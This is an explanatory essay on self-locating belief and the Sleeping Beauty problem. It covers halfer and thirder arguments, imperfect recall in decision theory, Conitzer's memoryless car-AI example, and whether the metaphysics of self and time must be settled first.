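# Self-locating belief under imperfect recall, and whether the metaphysics of self and time must be settled first

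## An agent that wakes without memory, and the questions it raises

Self-locating belief is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. A train passenger who has slept through several stops can know every station on the line and still not know where the train is. Probabilities are hard to apply to such beliefs when the agent has imperfect recall, meaning that it later loses information it once had. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what such an agent should believe, and about whether anyone can answer that question without first taking a position on what selves and times are.

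In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives an engineering version of the problem. Each car in his example has an AI that intervenes only in certain dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who will get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who will get into two. The AI in one of the cars now has to intervene. What probability should it assign to the driver being careful? The answer may well affect the driving decisions it is about to make.

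Suppose there are 1,000 such cars. The 500 careful drivers bring about 500 interventions and the 500 careless drivers bring about 1,000, so a careful driver is at the wheel in about one intervention out of three, which suggests an answer of 1/3. But the AI in every car will intervene at least once, so the fact that it is intervening does not seem to be evidence of which kind of driver the car has. Since half the cars have careful drivers, this suggests an answer of 1/2. Both arguments start from the same figures, and neither contains an arithmetic error.

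The same problem can arise without cars. *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*, a set of course slides by Conitzer, describes cheap sensors beside a highway that have no memory and do not communicate. A deer typically sets off a sensor twice and a bird once. If a sensor has just gone off, how probable is it that the animal is a bird?

### The Sleeping Beauty case

Philosophers discuss the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday a volunteer, Beauty, takes a drug that puts her to sleep, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, the experimenter wakes her briefly on Monday only. If it lands Tails, the experimenter wakes her briefly on Monday, puts her back to sleep, and wakes her briefly again on Tuesday. The drugs leave her with no memory of Monday's awakening and no way to keep track of the day. She knows all of these rules. There are therefore three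 kinds of awakening, Heads/Monday, Tails/Monday and Tails/Tuesday, and from the inside they are exactly alike. Beauty has just woken up. What should her probability for Heads be? (In the car, a careful driver plays the part of Heads and an intervention plays the part of an awakening.)

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000), which made the puzzle famous, introduces both main answers with "of course". Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty gave Heads 1/2 on Sunday and has since learned nothing she did not expect to learn. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions about a third of the awakenings would follow Heads. Elga adds that the problem arises as long as Beauty believes the set-up is as described, even if there is no real amnesia drug.

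A more everyday example shows that halfers disagree among themselves. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, the mathematician Peter Winkler imagines a new sleeping pill. In hospital trials, half the subjects slept through the night, and the other half woke once in the middle of the night but had forgotten it by morning. Charlie takes the pill in a bedroom with blackout shades, then wakes and cannot tell whether it is morning. Thirders give him a credence of 1/3 that the pill worked, and halfers give him 1/2. When he raises the shades and sees the sun, thirders raise his credence to 1/2. Halfers who follow the philosopher David Lewis raise it from 1/2 to 2/3, because the sun rules out the possibility that the pill failed and he has woken in the middle of the night. Double halfers leave it at 1/2.

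### Credence, evidence and position

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. The standard way to revise credences is conditioning. When an agent learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H should be her old credence in H and E together, divided by her old credence in E.

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

If someone gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of showing six and then learns that it shows an even number, her credence in six rises to (1/6) / (1/2), or 1/3. The rule works here because she already had a credence in "the die shows an even number", and because that sentence means the same thing before and after she learns it.

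The rule is easy to apply to one description of Beauty's evidence. Let E be "Beauty wakes at least once during the experiment". She was certain of E on Sunday, so P(E) is 1 and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. But on waking she can also think "I am awake now", and it is not obvious that this is the same evidence, because on Sunday "now" referred to Sunday. Her Sunday credences may contain nothing that corresponds to what she thinks on Monday, and in that case the formula has no earlier credence to start from. Winkler reports that many philosophers accept the standard axioms of probability but doubt that these axioms can handle a statement like "I am thirsty", whose truth changes with the time and the speaker.

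Two examples from 1979, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells, show why so many philosophers treat such beliefs as a category of their own. In John Perry's, a professor wants to be on time for a meeting and knows that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office. Then it strikes him that the meeting begins now, and he gets up. He had the right belief about the timetable all along, and what changed was his belief about where in the timetable he was. In Lewis's example two gods know every truth there is about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that the contents of belief must be finer than ways for the world to be. (Perry preferred to keep the contents as they were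 and to locate the difference in the mental state through which a person believes them.)

Lewis's replacement is the centred world, which is a possible world together with a marked time and a marked individual in it. Elga suggests this framework for a more technical treatment of Beauty's predicament. The experiment involves two relevant possible worlds, Heads and Tails, but three possible positions for Beauty, because the Tails world contains two awakenings. Unlike ordinary learning, waking up rules out neither world. Since Elga reserves the phrase "new information" for evidence that rules out worlds, he grants that Beauty receives none, but he still defends 1/3. He and the halfers therefore disagree about whether a change in an agent's position, with no change in which worlds are possible for her, can justify a change in her credence about a fact of the world, such as how a coin landed.

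### Two rules for dividing up an information set

Game theorists have terms for these cases that identify the source of the disagreement fairly precisely. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a decision problem as a tree of possible histories, in which chance determines some branches and the agent chooses others. An information set is a set of points in the tree that the agent cannot tell apart when it reaches one. The agent knows which set it is in and can form beliefs about where in the set it is, but its plan has to prescribe the same action at every point in the set, so the AI in the car cannot plan to brake harder the second time.

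With perfect recall, any two points in the same information set follow the same sequence of earlier information sets and actions. Beauty's problem breaks this condition, because Tails/Tuesday follows an earlier awakening and Heads/Monday does not. More unusually, Tails/Monday and Tails/Tuesday lie on the same branch, so in a Tails run of the experiment Beauty passes through her information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness.

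The usual way to calculate beliefs at an information set fails when the agent is absentminded. Normally the points in the set are mutually exclusive, so the agent can divide the probability of reaching each point by the probability of reaching the set. Beauty has a probability of 1/2 of reaching each of her three points, but these add up to 3/2, which cannot be a probability. Piccione and Rubinstein consider two alternatives, using an example with the same structure as Beauty's. The first divides by the sum anyway and gives each point (1/2) / (3/2), or 1/3, which matches the long-run share of visits to the set that are visits to that point. The second divides the probability of each complete history equally among the visits it contains. Heads keeps its 1/2, while the 1/2 for Tails is split into 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday.

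The two rules agree whenever there is no absentmindedness, so we can't tell from ordinary practice which to use when there is. Piccione and Rubinstein adopted the first for their paper, but they described the second as reasonable too and said they had no firm view about which was right.

### Forgetting as a design choice

Economists have paid relatively little attention to games of imperfect recall. Conitzer attributes this partly to the fact that it is generally impossible or morally wrong to make a person forget a specific piece of information. But a designer can build a software system that forgets everything at once, one whose nodes instantly share all data about all users, or almost anything in between.

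Designers can have practical reasons to make an agent forget some things. Designers of poker programs already use imperfect recall, because a program that drops some details of earlier play has fewer distinct situations to work out a strategy for. If a system that acts for many users keeps what it learns indefinitely and passes it freely between nodes, it puts privacy and security at risk, and it may end up using one user's data against that user's interests. Conitzer treats the choice of what to remember and share as a difficult optimisation problem in its own right.

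He also ties that choice to the question of how many agents there are. When two nodes share no information, or when a designer wipes a node's memory before it starts to represent a new user, one may think of the result as several agents. Piccione and Rubinstein trace a similar idea in game theory to a 1957 paper by John Isbell. On this reading, the decision maker is an organisation of many agents who have the same interests and act on different occasions. They all follow the same instructions, either because they cannot communicate well or because the instructions have to stay simple, and nobody forgets anything. The mathematics is the same for this organisation and for a sleeper with amnesia, and it leaves open whether the AI that intervenes in the car for the second time is the agent that intervened before.

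### Where the puzzle came from

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff wrote down the first examples of the puzzle in the mid-1980s, in work on the metaphysics of the self that he did not publish until later. That work defends a radical view of personal identity, on which all conscious experience belongs to a single subject. In his version, which used a large number of days, the agent wakes on every day after one result of the toss and on a single random day after the other. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker learned of the examples from Zuboff's work and, according to Elga, named the puzzle "Sleeping Beauty".

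Piccione and Rubinstein reached the same structure in 1997 through decision theory. They asked whether a plan that is best at the outset still looks best to a forgetful agent carrying it out. In 2000 Elga recast the problem as one about belief and argued for 1/3 without using bets or payoffs. Lewis replied the next year in defence of 1/2. In 2017 Winkler put the literature at about 100 articles. He judged that thirders had become dominant, and cited a halfer, Joel Pust, who concedes that most writers on the problem favour 1/3. Other dissenters include those who think either answer can be right, depending on how one reads the question, and those who think the problem has no correct answer because nobody can pose it properly.

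### Belief, action, and what selves and times are

What the agent should believe is a separate question from what it should do. Suppose the AI in each of the 1,000 cars must label its driver "careful" or "careless" at every intervention. If the designer wants as many correct labels as possible, the AI should always answer "careless", which is right 1,000 times out of 1,500. Both answers do equally well if the goal is to label as many cars correctly as possible, since each is right for 500 cars. The designer can work this out in advance for either goal without deciding what the AI's credence should be during an intervention. Winkler makes the same point about Beauty, who can find her best strategy for the whole experiment whatever her credences are, though he adds that credences ought to be reliable guides to action.

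Conitzer suggests that it may be impossible to resolve the puzzle definitively without "certain assumptions/insight about the metaphysics of time and self", because Beauty's evidence is so unusual. Writing as someone who has just woken, he asks: "how should I condition on the fact that 'I have now just been awoken'?" The difficulty lies in "I" and "now". If "I" refers to a human being who lasts through the week, then it was certain on Sunday that I would wake. If it refers to a single stretch of experience that exists only because of this awakening, it is much less clear that anyone was certain of anything about it on Sunday.

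Conitzer is more hopeful for the builder of an AI system. He writes that "perhaps it does not matter what theory of self-locating belief we use", so long as the designer combines it with the right decision theory. The designer would still have to work out which decision theory that is.

Philosophers disagree about whether he is right on either count. Thirders generally hold that a rational agent should become less confident of Heads on waking, because Tails brings more awakenings. Halfers hold that her credence should stay at 1/2, since Beauty was bound to wake whichever way the coin fell. Some philosophers object that metaphysics could not decide the matter, because a rational person's credence in a coin toss should not depend on which theory of personal identity is true. Others start from the fact that only one experience, among those of all people and times, seems to be present, or live,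 and they ask whether this is a fact about the world that the physical facts do not fix. Philosophers also disagree about whether one moment is objectively now or all moments are on a par, and the answer may affect what Beauty learns when she learns that she is awake now.

The remaining proposals try to avoid having to settle the metaphysics. One pairs each rule for belief with a decision theory that suits it, such as a credence of 1/3 with the rule that ranks acts by what they would cause, and a credence of 1/2 with the rule that ranks acts by how good the news would be that one performs them. The other drops the agent's credences and selects the policy that does best as judged before the agent first wakes. Conitzer mentions this second option too, but he is reluctant to give up beliefs altogether, because in a sufficiently complex environment it can help enormously to work out what is probable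 before deciding what to do.

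## The view that being awoken is evidence about the coin

Thirders think that Beauty should lower her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes. It isn't obvious that she can do this by standard conditioning, since on Sunday she may have had no credence in anything that corresponds to "I have just been awoken". Elga instead works out her credences on waking from what she ought to believe if she then learned a little more. Other thirders suppose that she was earlier in a state of mind in which she could already ask whether the researchers would wake her today, or they replace "I have just been awoken" with a sentence that contains no "I" or "now". These methods give the same answer for a human sleeper but different answers for some computer programs.

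### Elga's argument

Elga starts with what Beauty ought to think if she woke and then learned that the coin had landed Tails. She would know that it was either Monday or Tuesday. The two awakenings feel the same, and the same propositions about the world are true on both days, so under even a very weak principle of indifference, she should give each day equal credence. Learning Tails rules out Heads/Monday but doesn't change the ratio between her credences in the other two possibilities, so she must have given them equal credence before she learned it.

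The researchers wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they can toss it before or after waking her. Elga claims that her credence on waking should be the same either way, so he lets them toss it afterwards. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads is her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land Heads. Elga says this ought to be 1/2, even though the toss will decide whether she wakes again the next day. So Heads/Monday and Tails/Monday must also have had equal credence before she learned the day.

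P(Tails and Monday) = P(Tails and Tuesday)

P(Heads and Monday) = P(Tails and Monday)

The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3. The coin lands Heads only in Heads/Monday, so the credence in Heads is also 1/3.

Most of the dispute is about the Monday step. The statistician Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, observes that Elga in effect works backwards from the assumption that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. Lewis rejected that assumption and accepted 2/3. Neal calls Lewis's answer ridiculous, because by then Beauty knows nothing relevant that distinguishes her from any other well-rested person predicting the toss of a fair coin.

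Beauty was sure all along that she would wake, so Elga grants that waking gives her no new information in his sense. She has not forgotten anything either, since on Monday the drug has yet to act. He says that her position in time has become relevant to the outcome of the coin toss. If she was unsure on Sunday whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, her credence in Heads was 1/2 on either supposition. On waking, her credence in Heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is an average of the two.

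(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3

This reply shows that a credence of 1/3 is coherent, but not that Beauty must adopt it. Lewis can calculate the same kind of average from his own figures, a credence of 3/4 in Monday and of 2/3 in Heads given Monday, and the result is 1/2. Her position in time is relevant to the coin on his view too. The reply also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. On Sunday Beauty is certain that she will have a credence of 1/3 in Heads the next day, although she expects no new information and no lapse of reason in between. The principle requires her to adopt that credence on Sunday. Elga accepts the conflict and concludes that the principle is false.

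### Counting awakenings

A simpler argument is that over many runs of the experiment, about a third of all awakenings follow Heads. Elga, a thirder, adds that the same reasoning applies when the researchers run the experiment only once.

Halfers can accept the count and still ask why we should count awakenings rather than runs, half of which are Heads runs. Deriving Beauty's credence from the count requires assuming that she should treat her present awakening as if someone had picked it at random from all the awakenings in a long series of runs. Someone who did pick an awakening that way should give Heads a credence of 1/3. But nobody picked Beauty's awakening that way, and if there is only one run and the coin lands Heads, there is only one awakening to pick.

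Neal divides the assumption into two parts, using terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, an agent reasons as if she were a random member of a reference class, the group of observers (here, awakenings) she counts herself among. If the class contains only Beauty's awakenings during the experiment, the probability of Heads is 1/2. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she takes her own existence as evidence that the class is large. Tails puts twice as many awakenings in the class as Heads does, so adding this assumption lowers the probability of Heads to 1/3.

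Bostrom thinks the Self-Indication Assumption must be wrong because of what it implies in cosmology. Suppose two theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts the assumption will consider the more populous theory a trillion times more likely. Almost no experiment could change his mind, because the chance that the experiment was fraudulent or botched is far greater than one in a trillion. Neal replies that it matters how the theories differ. If they disagree about how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size, he accepts the philosopher's conclusion. If they disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks there is no clear answer, so the case cannot count against thirders.

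Rejecting the Self-Indication Assumption is not enough to reach 1/2 either. Neal points out that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives 1/2 only if the reference class is narrow. If the class includes every awakening of every human being, Beauty's extra awakening on Tails hardly changes the size of the class but nearly doubles her share of it, so her credence in Heads on waking comes out close to 1/3. A halfer who relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption therefore has to explain why Beauty should count only her own awakenings.

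### The Prince and the Sailor's Child

Neal tests the answer by adding a Prince, who sleeps in the same room as Beauty and takes the same drug. The researchers wake him on both days however the coin lands. He sees Beauty awake on one of his two awakenings after Heads and on both after Tails. Seeing her awake is therefore twice as probable given Tails, so when he does, he should give Heads a probability of 1/3. He tells Beauty this, and she has the same information and agrees that his reasoning is right for him. Neal finds no grounds for her to still answer 1/2 for herself. She could also work out the Prince's answer if he sat behind a curtain, and Neal asks whether it would matter if he were not there at all.

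A halfer can reply that the Prince might have woken to find Beauty asleep, whereas Beauty could never have found herself asleep. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, describes an exchange on this point. In Cian Dorr's variant, the researchers wake Beauty on both days, but after Heads they use a weaker drug, so her memory of Monday returns after a minute on Tuesday. In the first minute after waking, she should give each of the four combinations of coin and day a credence of 1/4. If no memory returns, she rules out Heads/Tuesday and her credence in Heads becomes 1/3. Bradley, a halfer, objected that this Beauty might have discovered that it was Heads/Tuesday, whereas the original Beauty could not, because she sleeps through it.

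Another of Neal's cases involves no drug and seems to meet this objection. A sailor stays with a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands Tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands Heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has not read. You are his child and know all this, but you have not seen the book. The probability that you are his only child is 1/3, because Heads gave your mother a 1/2 chance of having a child with him and Tails made it certain. If you then find that your city comes first in the book, your birth was certain either way and the probability rises to 1/2, as Elga says it does when Beauty learns that it is Monday. You could never have discovered that you had not been born, just as Beauty cannot discover that she is asleep.

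The halfer can still reply that your birth was uncertain, while Beauty was certain to wake. Neal suggests that we picture the Monday and Tuesday awakenings as "children" of the Beauty who went to sleep on Sunday, and he considers it inessential that they are much more closely related than real siblings. Someone who thinks the same Beauty wakes on both days will disagree. The case is more persuasive the more one already regards each awakening as a separate subject, so it does not let us avoid the metaphysics of the self.

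### Conditioning from inside a dream

Ackermans avoids the difficulty by leaving Beauty as one person and giving her lucid dreams, in which she knows she is dreaming. Whichever way the coin lands, she has one on Monday morning and another on Tuesday morning, and the researchers erase her memory on Monday evening, so she cannot tell the two dreams apart. They wake her each afternoon, except on Tuesday after Heads, when she stays asleep. While dreaming, she could therefore be in any of four positions, and waking up rules out Heads/Tuesday.

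Three premises are enough to rule out Lewis's position:

- While dreaming, Beauty gives Heads a credence of 1/2. Lewis held that only new relevant evidence can change a credence and that being woken today is not relevant to the coin. The dreamer has the evidence of the woken Beauty minus that one item, so he has to agree.
- While dreaming, she gives some credence to Heads/Tuesday, because she cannot tell which day it is.
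- On waking, she conditions on the fact that the researchers wake her today. Lewis's followers already condition when Beauty learns that it is Monday, and this evidence is of the same kind.

Let x be her dreaming credence in Heads/Monday. Her credence in Heads is 1/2, and some of that is in Heads/Tuesday, so x is less than 1/2. Her credence in Tails is also 1/2, and waking rules out no part of Tails.

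P(Heads | the researchers wake me today) = x / (x + 1/2)

This is below 1/2 whenever x is. If x is 0.4, for example, her credence in Heads falls to 4/9.

To reach exactly 1/3, Ackermans also assumes that the dreamer gives Monday and Tuesday equal credence and treats the day and the coin as independent. Nothing connects them while she dreams, since she has the dream in all four positions. Then x is 1/4, and the formula gives (1/4) / (3/4), or 1/3.

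In this version Beauty learns something when she wakes, because while dreaming she did not know that the researchers would wake her today. Double halfers can still resist the argument, because they deny that conditioning is the right response to evidence about one's own position. In a 2024 draft, *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans claimed to refute them too. In the January 2026 version of the later paper, Ackermans concedes that the argument does not refute double halfers, but says it refutes Lewis's view.

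Bradley's objection also has a technical form, on which conditioning is compulsory only when the things an agent could learn exclude one another and cover every case. The dreamer's situation fails this condition because she could never learn that the researchers don't wake her today. Ackermans answers with an example in which you have no idea which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin without showing you the result. If it lands Heads and the date is not June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds later you are alive. You could not have learned that you were dead, yet you should surely now be confident of Tails, and conditioning gives it 30/31. The update that would rescue Lewis's view keeps Heads at 1/2 by moving all the credence in Heads on later dates to Heads on June 1. This has the same effect as the Halfer Rule, which *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer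 2015) argues against.

Joel Pust raises a different worry. He argues that a thought containing "now" or "today" is available only at the moment when someone thinks it, so the dreamer could not have had a credence in what the woken Beauty learns. In the 2024 draft, Ackermans replies that "today" can refer to the whole period from midnight to midnight. "The researchers awaken me today" is then the same proposition, with the same truth value, during the morning dream and in the afternoon, and Beauty can condition on it. This requires her to know that midnight has not passed in the meantime, which she does. It also requires that "me" refer to the same person in the dream and after it. Few people would deny that a woman is the same person after waking up, but anyone who identifies the self with a single stretch of experience would have to deny it.

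The argument might seem to be about a different problem if Beauty does not dream, or if the rules of rationality do not apply to dreamers. Ackermans notes that philosophers often apply the same rules to artificial intelligence and to teams of scientists, which are never awake. The main reply is that people with the same relevant evidence should be permitted the same credences. Remembering a dream that she would have had anyway gives Beauty no evidence about the coin, so if she may not answer 1/2 after dreaming, she may not answer 1/2 without dreaming. A halfer can reject this principle and claim that the order in which an agent learns and forgets things also matters. But a dreamless Beauty can work out what she would believe if she had dreamt, and the halfer would have to explain why she should not adopt that belief.

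The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes a position of this kind. He proposes that on Sunday Beauty should choose the updating rule that makes her credences most accurate on average over the occasions when she will next apply it, and he derives 1/2. Ackermans shows that this result depends on when the researchers erase her memory, a detail that authors had treated as unimportant. In Schwarz's version, they erase her memory of Monday only after Tails. In Lewis's version, they erase it in either case, so after Heads Beauty also reaches Wednesday with only her Sunday credences to update from. Wednesday then counts as a further occasion in the average, and the rule gives 1/3. In Elga's version, where the drug follows every awakening, it gives 3/7. Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over occasions that Beauty cannot tell apart. The repaired rule gives 1/2 for all three versions if she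 does not dream. With the dreams, it gives each of her four dreaming positions 1/4, and she then reaches 1/3 by conditioning.

The same detail limits the lucid-dream argument. If the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after Tails, she will remember Monday when she dreams on Tuesday after Heads. If she has no such memory while dreaming, she can rule out Heads/Tuesday before she wakes. She is then left with the three possibilities of the original puzzle and no independent way to assign credences to them. Ackermans grants that the argument does not apply to this version of the puzzle, which several well-known papers use.

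### Evidence without "I" or "now"

Neal's method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, removes indexical words from the evidence. An agent conditions on every detail of what she remembers and experiences, but treats it as information about what the world contains. Beauty's evidence is that an awakening with exactly this experience occurs at some time in the experiment. That sentence means the same thing on Sunday as on Monday, so she can have a credence in it beforehand, and the ordinary formula applies.

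Her two awakenings would not be identical. Neal mentions a fly that crawls up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and small differences in heart rate and blood glucose that would affect her thoughts. Let p be the probability that any given awakening has exactly the experience she is now having, and suppose the awakenings are independent in this respect. That experience has one chance to occur if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, in which case it fails to occur only if both awakenings lack it.

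P(experience occurs | Heads) = p

P(experience occurs | Tails) = 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Since Heads and Tails start out equally probable, her new credence in Heads is the first figure divided by the sum of the two.

P(Heads | experience occurs) = p / (3p − p²) = 1 / (3 − p)

For a human, p is tiny, so the result is practically 1/3. If p is 1, meaning Beauty is certain to have this experience at every awakening, the result is 1/2. Cisewski and co-authors published a model of the same type in 2016, in which Beauty conditions on having the experience on Monday or Tuesday, and they defend credences between 1/3 and 1/2.

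This gives thirders a more direct answer to the charge that Beauty has learned nothing. She knew that she would wake, but not that anyone would wake to this particular fly on this part of the wall. Her evidence rules out possible worlds, so it is new information even by Elga's definition. Elga did not want to rely on such evidence, and he answers 1/3 even if Beauty knew on Sunday exactly what she would experience on Monday. But if she did know, it was certain on Sunday that the experience would occur, and Neal's method gives 1/2. Elga and Neal are both thirders, but they disagree about what the evidence is.

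Neal argues that apparent absurdities, such as a fly bearing on a coin toss, come from using only part of one's evidence. Suppose you are one of an unknown number of subjects in an experiment, with every number from 1 to 20 equally likely, and each subject tosses a coin three times. You record Heads, Tails, Tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded that sequence, the probability of there being 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069. That can't be right, because you were bound to record some sequence, and which one should make no difference. If you instead condition on everything you know, including your age, your school and your opinion of rice pudding, the probability of 20 subjects becomes 0.095, whatever sequence you recorded. This is because the chance that some subject fits the whole description is tiny and almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects.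 For the same reason, if p is already one in a million, a further detail such as the fly that halves it changes Beauty's credence in Heads by less than one part in ten million.

Neal also says that the answer would return to 1/2 if each awakening had a unique essence besides its experiences, and if Beauty somehow knew the essence of her present awakening and conditioned on it. A second awakening would then not make her evidence more likely, because it would have a different essence. Neal finds such essences mystical and prefers to do without them unless omitting them leads to implausible results. Someone who believes in a further fact about which experience is one's own could see them as a crude description of something real.

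### When the same program runs twice

Neal thinks that perfectly identical awakenings are arguably impossible in principle, and he warns against drawing conclusions from fantastic assumptions. He also sets aside universes so large that they probably contain several observers with exactly the same memories. Setting aside identical awakenings seems fair for a human sleeper, but it is not fair for software, because a designer can routinely restore a program to an earlier state and give it the same input again.

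The formula changes slightly in this case because the two runs are no longer independent. Let r be the probability, given Tails, that the other run has the same experience if this one does.

P(experience occurs | Tails) = 2p − pr

P(Heads | experience occurs) = 1 / (3 − r)

If the runs are independent, r equals p and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If a designer resets the program and replays its input exactly, r is 1 and the program's credence in Heads should be 1/2, however unusual the input is, because a second run that repeats the first gives the evidence no second chance to occur. The AI in one of Conitzer's cars receives new camera images at every intervention, so r is close to 0 and its credence in a careful driver should be close to 1/3.

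The complaint about irrelevant details is much harder to answer here. Suppose a program's two runs would be identical except for one random bit that it reads, drawn afresh in each run. Before it reads the bit, its credence in Heads is 1/2. Whether the bit is 0 or 1, r is then 1/2 and its credence becomes 1 / 2.5, or 2/5. The program can therefore foresee that its credence will fall to 2/5, yet the method keeps its credence at 1/2 until it has read the bit. With ten random bits instead of one, its credence falls to about 0.3334.

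The arithmetic is correct. "Some run reads 0" and "some run reads 1" can both be true after Tails, so their probabilities, 5/8 each, can add up to more than 1. It is doubtful whether either sentence expresses all that the program has learned, since it also seems to know that *this* run read 0. In the 2024 draft Ackermans makes a similar but more general complaint, that models which omit the self-locating side of Beauty's evidence are "insufficiently strong", but does not argue for it there. Some of Neal's defenders see the omission as a merit. The forum post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* describes his analysis as the only one its author knows of that applies probability theory properly, uses legitimate propositions and includes all the relevant information. Elga's argument does not depend on how much the two awakenings have in common, and if it is sound, the replayed program should answer 1/3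 before it reads any bits.

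## The view that being awoken says nothing about the coin

Halfers hold that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence. Beauty was certain on Sunday that the researchers would wake her, and waking rules out no possible world, so halfers conclude that her credence in Heads should stay at 1/2.

The argument is more forceful when the coin is biased. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Joseph Halpern (2018) supposes that Heads has a probability of 0.99 and leads to one awakening, while Tails has a probability of 0.01 and leads to 9,900. Beauty goes to sleep almost certain of Heads. A thirder has to say she should wake up 99 per cent sure of Tails, although she knew all along that she would wake up.

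A thirder can also foresee her own change of mind, which violates the Reflection Principle. Elga gave up this principle to keep his answer. *Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre 2024) gives a simple version of the principle, where s is an earlier time and t a later one.

P_s(A | P_t(A) = r) = r

An agent should have credence r in A conditional on her later having credence r in A. If she is certain that she will later have that credence, she should adopt it now. A halfer, unlike a thirder, has the same credence in Heads on waking as she had on Sunday.

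The principle needs some exceptions. Someone who has just seen a coin land heads should be certain of it now, even if she knows that in a year she will have forgotten the result and will give heads a probability of 1/2. But Beauty has forgotten nothing when she wakes on Monday, so it is harder for the thirder to claim this exception. Some thirders say they don't need one. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the 1/3 answer satisfies the standard principles of rationality once one represents the problem correctly.

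### Lewis's version

David Lewis combined the halfer's argument with ordinary conditioning. Beauty wakes with a credence of 1/2 in Heads/Monday and divides the other 1/2 equally between Tails/Monday and Tails/Tuesday. If the researchers then tell her it is Monday, she rules out Tails/Tuesday.

P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

An unequal division would not help much. As long as she gives Tails/Tuesday any credence, ruling it out and conditioning must raise her credence in Heads above 1/2. With an equal division, she becomes 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if the researchers have not yet tossed it, as in Elga's argument.

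Lewis accepted that an agent who learns it is Monday should raise her credence in heads to 2/3. He held that this news is "inadmissible" evidence, meaning that, like a reliable report of the result, it entitles her to depart from the known chances. In *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, Pust defends halfers but finds no chance in the set-up that could support a credence of 2/3.

Lewis's position also violates the Reflection Principle. Beauty knows on Sunday that, however the coin lands, her credence in Heads will be 2/3 on Monday after the researchers tell her the day, yet her credence on Sunday is 1/2. Conitzer considers this arguably more serious than the thirder's violation, because Beauty knows what day it is when her credence is 2/3. A bookmaker could exploit the change with one bet on Sunday and another on Monday.

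### The Halfer Rule

The best-known general rule that gives the double halfer's answers is the Halfer Rule, named by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Let E be the agent's total evidence, including evidence about her own position. Let E* be the strongest uncentred proposition that E entails, namely that one of the worlds compatible with E is actual. Under the rule, her new credence in a claim H about the world is her prior credence in H conditional on E*.

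P_new(H) = P_old(H | E*)

She then divides her credence in each remaining world among the positions she might occupy in it. Button and colleagues call the rule "Compartmentalized Conditioning". They trace it to a 1993 paper by Halpern and Mark Tuttle and name Christopher Meacham as its advocate.

When Beauty wakes, E* is "Beauty is awake at some time during the experiment". This is true after Heads and after Tails, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. If she learns it is Monday, E* becomes "Beauty is awake on Monday", which is also true in both worlds, so her credence is still 1/2. If she learns it is Tuesday, E* is false in the Heads world, so her credence in Heads falls to 0.

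The rule's drawback is that a double halfer has to give up conditioning on evidence about her position. Before she learns that it is Monday, her credence is 1/2 in Heads/Monday and, if she splits Tails evenly, 1/4 in Tails/Monday. Afterwards it is 1/2 in each, whereas conditioning would have preserved the 2 to 1 ratio. *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure*, a forum post, describes a more extreme case in which Beauty learns that this is her first awakening. She rules out 99.9999% of the positions she might have occupied after Tails, but her credence in Tails stays the same.

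Nick Bostrom, a double halfer, replies that this does not violate conditioning. Beauty is in a different position before and after she gets the news, and he thinks the stages of a person at different times need not agree. The post rejects this defence. The defence also seems to weaken the original argument for 1/2, which relied on Beauty carrying her Sunday credence over to Monday. If her stages need not agree in general, a halfer has to explain why her Sunday and Monday stages should.

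### Losing track of time

Halpern does not think forgetting is the main source of the puzzle. He represents an experiment as a set of runs, each a complete history, and calls each moment in a run a point. The coin's chances give each run a probability. Beauty has to turn these into probabilities for the three points at which she might be awake.

He compares two approaches that correspond to Piccione and Rubinstein's two rules, and calls them the HT approach, after himself and Tuttle, and the Elga approach. The HT approach keeps each run's probability fixed, while the Elga approach gives every point the full probability of its run and then rescales. If β is the probability that the coin lands Heads, Beauty's credence in Heads on waking is as follows.

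HT approach: β

Elga approach: β / (2 − β)

For a fair coin these are 1/2 and 1/3. The two approaches agree whenever every run the agent considers possible passes through her information set the same number of times. This is always true in what Halpern calls a synchronous system, where the agent knows what time it is. He calls Beauty's system asynchronous because she doesn't know the day.

The same runs and points describe someone who forgets nothing but does not notice time passing. After Heads she waits one round before the experimenters tell her the experiment is over, and after Tails she waits two. While she waits, she faces the same choice between 1/2 and 1/3, so the puzzle doesn't require amnesia.

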